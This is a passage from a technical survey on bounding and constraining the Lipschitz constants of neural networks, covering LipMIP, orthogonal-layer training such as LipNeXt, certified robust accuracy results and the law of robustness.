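The main version of ECLipsE chooses each $T_k$ with a small semidefinite program that takes the next layer into account. A faster version uses the same multiplier throughout a layer, setting $T_k=t_kI$ with $1/t_k$ equal to the spectral norm of $W_kM_{k-1}^{-1}W_k^\top$. The faster version's bound is never worse than the product bound, but it is tighter by at most a factor of $\sqrt2$ per activation layer.

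The table compares the methods on three small networks, with the Euclidean norm and exact arithmetic.

| Network | Product bound | Layerwise, equal multipliers | LipSDP | SeqLip, all patterns | Exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle network from above | 6.93 | 4.90 | 3.46 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| Ten copies of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ | 1,024 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten copies of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |

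In the second network, the two paths through each copy have opposite slopes, so having both units on would not make the function steeper. LipSDP and SeqLip account for this. The layerwise formula loses a factor of $\sqrt2$ per copy because its multipliers don't depend on the next matrix. All four methods fail on the third network because none of them checks whether any input can switch all the units on at once.

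Restricting the inputs to a neighbourhood helps with this problem. If $x$ stays between 0.5 and 1.5, the first unit of every copy is always on and the second always off. Their slopes are therefore 1 and 0, and LipSDP with these slopes returns the exact constant. Xu and Sivaranjani extended their layerwise method to such local bounds in 2025.

### Exact calculation by integer programming

Finding the exact constant requires checking which on-off patterns can occur. LipMIP, by Jordan and Dimakis, does this by solving a mixed-integer program, the kind of problem that also gives exact certificates for tree ensembles. It works on a bounded region, such as a box around an input, so the constant it finds is local.

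The method first works out a range for the value that enters each hidden unit. If the value $v$ must lie between $-2$ and $3$, the program adds a variable $a$ that is 0 or 1 and the constraints

$$v\le3a,\qquad v\ge-2(1-a).$$

With $a=1$ they force $v$ to lie between 0 and 3, so the unit is on. With $a=0$, $v$ lies between $-2$ and 0, and the unit is off. The program then writes out the calculation of the gradient, which runs backwards through the network and multiplies by $a$ at each unit. Such a product also reduces to linear constraints. If $g$ lies between $-5$ and $5$, the constraints

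$$-5a\le y\le5a,\qquad g-5(1-a)\le y\le g+5(1-a)$$

force $y=ag$. The solver maximizes the size of the gradient over all inputs in the region and all patterns that those inputs allow.

The 1-norm and $\infty$-norm of the gradient fit into this linear form, but the Euclidean norm does not. A Lipschitz constant for the $\infty$-norm also bounds the Euclidean constant, because the Euclidean length of a gradient is at most the sum of its absolute entries, but for an image with 784 pixels this bound can be up to 28 times too large.

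The solver's running time can grow exponentially with the number of units that can switch on or off within the region. A smaller region helps because more units stay in one state throughout it. If the solver runs out of time, its current upper bound is still valid. Jordan and Dimakis do not expect the method to work for the largest image classifiers. They recommend it partly for measuring the errors of faster methods on small networks.

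LipMIP is exact only for networks in what Jordan and Dimakis call general position, which rules out coincidences between the places where units switch. In $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, both units switch at $x=0$. LipMIP's constraints allow both to be on there, so the program returns 2 instead of the true constant, 1. Jordan and Dimakis prove that the set of weights that produce such coincidences has measure zero, so a trained network is unlikely to have them.

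The exact constant can still be very sensitive to the weights near such a coincidence. For any $\eta>0$, the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+\eta)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has slope 2 between $-\eta$ and 0, so its constant is 2 however small $\eta$ is. At $\eta=0$ the constant is 1. A rounding error in a single weight could therefore double the constant while hardly changing the function's values.

### Measured gaps in larger networks

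For networks too large for exact methods, researchers can still compare an upper and a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Khromov and Singh (2024), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, did this for a range of architectures and datasets, using the product bound as the upper bound and the largest gradient norm at the training examples as the lower bound.

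The gap was wide, and they concluded that the lower bound is much closer to the true constant. One reason is that the lower bound rose only slightly when they looked for steep gradients at many more points, beyond the training examples. This agrees with the grid searches of Scaman and Virmaux on networks with two input variables. But with thousands of input variables, any search covers only a tiny part of the space and could miss a narrow steep region.

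Both bounds grew during training. Some growth is expected under cross-entropy loss, and because the margins grow too, it does not by itself mean that the network is becoming less robust.

As Khromov and Singh widened the networks, both bounds rose and then fell, peaking near the width at which the network could just fit the training data. The readout weights of unregularized random-feature models peak at the same point, possibly for a similar reason. Beyond that point, a network with more parameters can have a smaller Lipschitz constant, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how steep a trained network is.

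## Networks trained to have a small constant, and what that costs

Ordinary training usually produces networks whose Lipschitz bounds are too large for useful certificates. Engineers can avoid this by keeping every layer's Lipschitz constant at 1 throughout training, so that the product bound is also 1. One forward pass is then enough to certify a prediction, but the network is less accurate on unaltered inputs than an ordinary one.

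### Why the layers should preserve length

An easy way to give every layer a constant of 1 is spectral normalization, which divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. But the product bound can still be very loose. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by $1$ and $\tfrac12$, and the next multiplies them by $\tfrac12$ and $1$. Each layer has constant 1, but together they halve every vector. Ten such pairs shrink every vector by a factor of 1,024, while the product bound is still 1. The certificates remain valid, but they are about a thousand times too small because the margins have shrunk.

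Orthogonal matrices avoid this. A square matrix $W$ is orthogonal if $W^\top W=I$, and multiplying by it never changes a vector's length. All its singular values are 1, so it doesn't stretch any direction more than another, and the alignment of directions between layers doesn't matter.

The activation should preserve length too. ReLU does not, because it sets negative entries to zero. The absolute value multiplies each entry by $1$ or $-1$, except at its kink. If a network alternates square orthogonal layers with absolute values, its matrix of slopes at any input away from the kinks is a product of orthogonal matrices and so is orthogonal, which makes the product bound of 1 exact. In a real classifier, the bound is still somewhat loose because the final layers reduce a large array of numbers to a few scores.

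ReLU can still be useful in a residual layer. For example, $x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=-|x|$ has constant 1, although the sum rule gives a bound of 3. The general form is

$$x-\frac{2}{\|W\|^2}\,W^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b).$$

The layer's Jacobian is symmetric with eigenvalues between $-1$ and $1$, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 for every $W$ and $b$. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz residual ReLU networks can approximate every real-valued 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set.

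### Three ways to keep weights orthogonal

Parseval networks, which Cisse and co-workers introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the training loss for each layer:

$$\frac\beta2\,\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2 .$$

The penalty is zero only if $W^\top W=I$. With $\beta$ and the learning rate both equal to $\tfrac12$, a gradient step on the penalty alone turns each singular value $s$ into $s(3-s^2)/2$. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999 in successive steps. But gradient steps on the classification loss keep moving the weights away from orthogonality, and more than a few correction steps after each update would take too much computation, so the singular values end up close to 1 but not exactly 1. If each of 30 layers has spectral norm 1.02, the product bound is 1.81, and a valid certificate has to use that number.

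A second approach lets training adjust an unrestricted matrix $\theta$ and computes an orthogonal matrix from it. With $S=\theta-\theta^\top$, the Cayley transform is

$$Q=(I-S)(I+S)^{-1}.$$

Because $S^\top=-S$ and all the factors commute,

$$Q^\top Q=(I-S)^{-1}(I+S)(I-S)(I+S)^{-1}=I .$$

In two dimensions, $S$ has zeros on the diagonal and entries $s$ and $-s$ off it. For $s=\tfrac12$ the formula gives

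$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

a rotation by about 53 degrees. The matrix exponential $I+S+\tfrac12S^2+\dots$ is also orthogonal and can replace the Cayley transform.

With either map, the layer has constant 1 for every $\theta$. The drawback is that each training step must evaluate the map for every layer and differentiate through it. For convolutions, several methods apply the map separately at each frequency, which requires Fourier transforms even after training.

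The third approach changes the training step so that an orthogonal matrix stays orthogonal. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$. The symmetric part of $W^\top G$ would stretch or shrink vectors, so the method discards it. The remaining part, $A=\tfrac12(W^\top G-G^\top W)$, describes a rotation, and the step with learning rate $\alpha$ is

$$W_{\text{new}}=W\exp(-\alpha A).$$

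For example, let $W=I$, $\alpha=0.1$ and

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}0.3&-0.2\\0.4&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

An ordinary step to $I-0.1G$ would shorten every vector. The off-diagonal entries of $A$ are $-0.3$ and $0.3$, so the new method rotates $W$ by 0.03 radians without changing any lengths.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use this approach to train networks with up to two billion parameters. Calculating the exponential exactly would be slow, but the steps in large networks are small, so they replace $\exp(B)$ with $I+B+\tfrac12B^2$ when $B$ is small enough. This matrix is not quite orthogonal, because

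$$\big(I+B+\tfrac12B^2\big)^\top\big(I+B+\tfrac12B^2\big)=I+\tfrac14B^4 .$$

For a rotation by 0.03 radians, the approximation lengthens vectors by about one part in ten million. This error never shortens a vector, so it accumulates, and 10,000 such steps would raise the layer's Lipschitz constant to about 1.001. Hu and colleagues therefore replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch (one pass through the training data). They also train with low-precision arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues warn that whether the constant is valid then depends on rounding throughout the calculation.

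This kind of step works for matrices, but Brau and colleagues know of no version that acts directly on the kernel of a convolution. LipNeXt has no convolutions. It shifts some channels of the image by one pixel up, down, left or right, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to $1$ or $-1$. Such a convolution can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign. The theorem needs the image to be large enough relative to the kernel. On a ring of three pixels, for example, the kernel $(\tfrac23,\tfrac23,-\tfrac13)$ also preserves length. Without the shifts, LipNeXt's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

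### Training for large margins

A network with constant 1 can classify every training image correctly and still have tiny certificates, if its decision boundary runs close to the images. The loss therefore has to reward margins. To certify a Euclidean radius of $\varepsilon=36/255\approx0.14$ with a constant of 1, the margin must exceed $m=\sqrt2\,\varepsilon\approx0.20$. A common loss subtracts $m$ from the correct class's score before applying cross-entropy, and also divides the scores by a temperature $t$. With two classes and margin $M$, it is

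$$t\,\ln\!\big(1+e^{(m-M)/t}\big).$$

As $t$ approaches zero, the loss becomes $\max(0,\,m-M)$, which is zero for every example that already has the required margin. The temperature $t$ determines how strongly training pushes such examples further from the boundary. At $M=0.4$, twice the required margin, a small increase in the margin lowers the loss by 45% of that increase for $t=1$, but by less than 2% for $t=0.05$. Brau and colleagues report that a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii and lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

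### Accuracy with and without an attacker

The table gives results for CIFAR-10, including two earlier networks with constant 1, AOL (2022) and BRONet (2025). The last three columns show certified robust accuracy at Euclidean radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. A perturbation of radius 36/255 can change one colour value by 36 of its 255 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values by about two thirds of a step each.

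| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, extra images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, extra images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

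AOL has the lowest clean accuracy, but among the networks trained without extra images, it has the highest certified accuracy at radius 0.42. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. The networks in the last two rows were also trained on artificial images from a diffusion model, which raised certified accuracy at every radius. Brau and colleagues cite a study in which each doubling of the training set improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 5%.

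The classes in CIFAR-10 do not overlap enough to explain these losses. The distances that Huster and colleagues measured would allow a radius of 2.29 for most images, but the best network in the table certifies only 55.8% of the test images at a radius of 0.42. The difficulty must lie in training or in generalizing to new images.

On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, certified accuracy is much lower. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius.

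| Network | Parameters | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, extra images | 86 million | 0.14 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet (2023) | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The two LipNeXt networks are the same size, so the 16-point difference in clean accuracy is the loss from training for radius 1 instead of 0.14. At radius 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 8 points higher than LiResNet's, but it has about 40 times as many parameters. At the smaller radius, it is only half a point ahead of BRONet, although BRONet was trained on artificial images as well as real ones.

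On 400 of the ImageNet classes, widening the layers to increase the parameter count from 64 million to one billion raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, or nearly 2 percentage points per doubling of the parameter count. Making the network deeper than 64 layers did not help.

Randomized smoothing achieves much higher certified accuracy on ImageNet than networks trained to have a small constant. In 2022, Carlini and co-workers reached a certified accuracy of 71% at radius 0.5 by using a diffusion model to remove the added noise before classifying the image. But smoothing is slow, and its certificates can be wrong. Hu and colleagues say the rate of false certificates is usually below 0.1%, which they consider too high for security-critical uses. A network with a known constant is the better choice if certificates must be immediate or certain, but at present it is much less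 accurate.

### Transformers with a Lipschitz bound

Language models are harder to constrain because ordinary self-attention is not Lipschitz. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, removed layer normalization and limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. They also replaced each residual connection $x+G(x)$ with the weighted average

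$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,G(x),$$

where $N$ is the number of layers. If $G$ has constant 1, so does the average, whereas $x+G(x)$ could double distances at every layer. Finally, they divided the attention scores by the vectors' dimension $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$, which gives attention a constant of 1 as long as its input vectors have a root-mean-square size of at most 1.

They trained models with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text.

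| Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| none (ordinary transformer) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

With a limit of 1, the internal vectors stay small enough for the guarantee on attention to hold. With higher limits, they may grow from layer to layer, and the bound on attention grows with the square of their size. These increases multiply, so the bound becomes extremely large.

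The true constants may be much smaller than the proven bounds. Newhouse and colleagues observed that the largest internal value of the model in the third row was 160 on a large batch of text, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary transformer. This suggests that the model operates far from the worst case the calculation assumes, but small values do not rule out steep slopes. The constrained model with a small *provable* bound was much less accurate, but this does not show that an accurate transformer must have a large constant.

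Even a bound of 10 would guarantee little about the effect of changing a text. The bound applies to changes in the vectors that represent tokens, measured by the largest root-mean-square change in any one vector. Replacing a word can move its vector by as much as 2 in this norm, far more than the tiny changes that certificates usually cover.

The constraint reduced performance much less in smaller experiments. A transformer with a bound below 2 reached a lower loss on Shakespeare's text than a published baseline, although that baseline may not have been well tuned. On CIFAR-10, two simple networks had a clean accuracy of about 45%, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with 7,618.8. The network with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy under attack, so rescaling alone does not explain its smaller bound.

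### How small can the constant be?

If two inputs a distance $r$ apart have targets $1$ and $-1$, every function that fits both has a constant of at least $2/r$. For a whole dataset, the closest pair with different targets can therefore force a large constant. The largest ratio

$$L=\max_{i\neq j}\frac{|y_i-y_j|}{\|x_i-x_j\|_2}$$

is always enough, because the function

$$f(x)=\min_i\big\{y_i+L\|x-x_i\|_2\big\}$$

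fits every example and has constant $L$. For random points on the unit sphere in many dimensions, distances are close to $\sqrt2$, so labels of $\pm1$ require a constant of only about 1.4.

But this function has to store every example, which takes $n(d+1)$ numbers for $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each. Fitting $n$ labels normally takes only about $n$ parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a model with so few parameters must be steeper. Let the labels lie between $-1$ and $1$ and contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If a model with $p$ parameters has a mean squared training error of at most $\sigma^2-\epsilon$, then with high probability

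$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. This is the law of robustness. A constant of order 1 thus takes about $nd$ parameters, $d$ times as many as fitting alone. The law is essentially the best possible, since Bubeck and Sellke construct functions that achieve this trade-off for every $p$ from about $n$ to $nd$.

For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, with $n=50{,}000$ and $d=3{,}072$, the square root is 55 for 50,000 parameters, 12 for a million and 1 for 154 million. These figures are for inputs of length about 1. If the inputs are 30 times as long, the constants are 30 times smaller.

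### Why the law holds, and what it assumes

The proof starts with one fixed function. In high dimensions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value at almost all inputs. Bubeck and Sellke assume that the data have this property, which they call isoperimetry:

$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\big)\le2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$$

for every bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$, where $c$ is a fixed number. Uniform distributions on a sphere satisfy it, as do suitably scaled normal distributions. With $d=100$ and $c=L=1$, the probability that $f(x)$ differs from its average by 1 or more is below $10^{-21}$.

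To fit random labels of $\pm1$, a function must differ from its average by at least 1 at about half of the examples. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ does this on $n$ independent examples in $d$ dimensions with probability roughly $e^{-nd/L^2}$, ignoring constants. A model with $p$ parameters can represent about $e^p$ noticeably different functions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. If $p$ is much smaller than $nd/L^2$, probably none of them fits the labels. Solving for $L$ gives the law that fitting them requires $L$ to be at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

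Counting the functions in this way requires that small changes in the parameters have small effects. Bubeck and Sellke assume that for some number $J$,

$$\sup_x|f(x;\theta)-f(x;\theta')|\le J\,\|\theta-\theta'\|,$$

which means that the model is Lipschitz in its parameters, uniformly over all inputs. A decision tree violates this. If we move a threshold from 0 to 0.001, the prediction at 0.0005 changes by the full height of the jump, and the same happens for any smaller move. For hard trees the conclusion is trivially true anyway, since their Lipschitz constant in the input is infinite. A soft tree with fixed split inputs does satisfy the assumption. Moving one threshold by $\delta$ changes its output by at most $cR\delta/4$, where $c$ is now the steepness, and $J$ enters the law only through a logarithm.

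The parameters must also be limited in size, because a single parameter with enough digits could specify any function on a long list. Bubeck and Sellke give a three-layer network with huge weights that violates the law, though it uses a very unusual activation. For two-layer networks, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that no limit on the weights is necessary. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proves this for ReLU and other piecewise linear activations, up to a logarithmic factor. For $n$ examples and $m$ hidden units, the bound is of order $\sqrt{n/m}$, or about 10 for 50,000 examples and 500 units.

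Shmalo argues that large weights cannot cancel each other out completely. A ReLU unit adds a kink along a hyperplane, and kinks on different hyperplanes meet only in a much smaller set. Elsewhere on a unit's hyperplane, the slope of the whole network jumps by the size of that unit's kink. If the network has Lipschitz constant $L$, its slope in any direction lies between $-L$ and $L$, so the jump is at most $2L$. The constant therefore limits the size of the kinks, however large the original weights are. For smooth activations, which have no kinks, the conjecture remains open for most widths.

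### What the law implies for real models

The law has no practical force as a numerical bound. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* gives a version with explicit constants:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ge\frac{\varepsilon}{2^9}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{cQ}}\quad\text{if}\quad n\varepsilon^2\ge2^{12}\ln\frac{16}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure and $Q$ takes the place of $p$ with its logarithmic factors. For $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0.01$, *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) thus needs about 121,000 examples, more than twice as many as CIFAR-10 has for training. Even then, the bound exceeds 1 only if $nd/(cQ)$ is above a million. The useful part is how the constant scales with $n$, $d$ and $p$.

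Bubeck and Sellke compare this scaling with published experiments on MNIST, a comparison they stress is highly speculative. There, accuracy under attack rose from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The images have 784 pixels but vary in far fewer independent ways. If their effective dimension is 15 to 150, $nd$ is about 1 to 10 million, much closer to the observed parameter counts than the number of training images, 60,000. However, the experiments measured accuracy on new images under per-pixel attacks, while the law concerns training error and the Euclidean Lipschitz constant.

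For ImageNet, the same reasoning suggests that a robust model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. The largest LipNeXt has 2 billion, and certified accuracy was still rising with model size. This agrees with the prediction but is weak evidence for it, because the law applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level in the labels. A model whose training error stays at the noise level can have a small Lipschitz constant with few parameters, so Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early might avoid the trade-off.

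Fitting noise can also make a model's error under attack lower on training data than on new data, and extra parameters do not remove this gap. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares the two squared errors. On new data, the error is at least the noise variance $\sigma^2$ for any model. If the training error is $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$ without an attack, an attack of size $\rho$ can raise it to at most $(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon}+L\rho)^2$, where $L$ is the model's Lipschitz constant. For $\sigma^2=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.19$, the training error under attack is below 1 whenever $L\rho<0.1$, so a smaller $L$ guarantees the gap for larger attacks.

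*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption, and More and colleagues give the resulting lower bound as order $n^{1/d}$, however many parameters the model has. The two-point argument explains the exponent, because $n$ points in a bounded region of dimension $d$ have neighbours about $n^{-1/d}$ away, and noise gives some of these neighbours different labels. For a million examples, the bound is of order 1,000 in two dimensions but only 1.15 in a hundred. It therefore matters mainly in low dimensions, whereas the original law is strongest in high dimensions.

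### A version for classifiers that jump

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, object that the law is uninformative for classifiers, because rescaling the scores changes the Lipschitz constant but not the decisions. They replace the constant with the average distance $S$ from an input to the decision boundary. For a finite collection $\mathcal F$ of classifiers, they prove that if one of them makes noticeably fewer training errors than the lowest error rate any of them can achieve on new data, then in high dimensions

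$$S\;\lesssim\;\frac1\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal F|}{nd}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two error rates. The logarithm plays the role of the number of parameters. The assumptions are isoperimetry, a bounded and connected input space, and a technical condition on which class the boundary points belong to.

This version does not require the classifier to be continuous, or Lipschitz in its parameters. It can therefore apply to tree ensembles, because a computer stores thresholds and leaf values in a fixed number of bits, so it can represent only finitely many ensembles of a given size. In this sense, a tree ensemble that fits noisy labels also has to be large to be robust.

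Von Berg and colleagues consider classifiers that choose a class by the sign of a score $g$. If $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, the certified radius at $x$ is $|g(x)|/L$. They prove a similar limit on the average certified radius when $g$ is Lipschitz in both the input and the parameters. A model that fits noise with too few parameters must therefore have small certified radii on average.

They also trained networks of increasing width on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until they classified at least 99% of the training images correctly. The distance to the boundary, estimated with attacks, increased with width and followed the same trend as test accuracy. Networks with step activations on MNIST behaved the same way. But attacks can only overestimate the distance, and may do so badly for step activations, as they can for tree ensembles. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the distance, so it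 would have been consistent with the wide networks being no more robust than the narrow ones.
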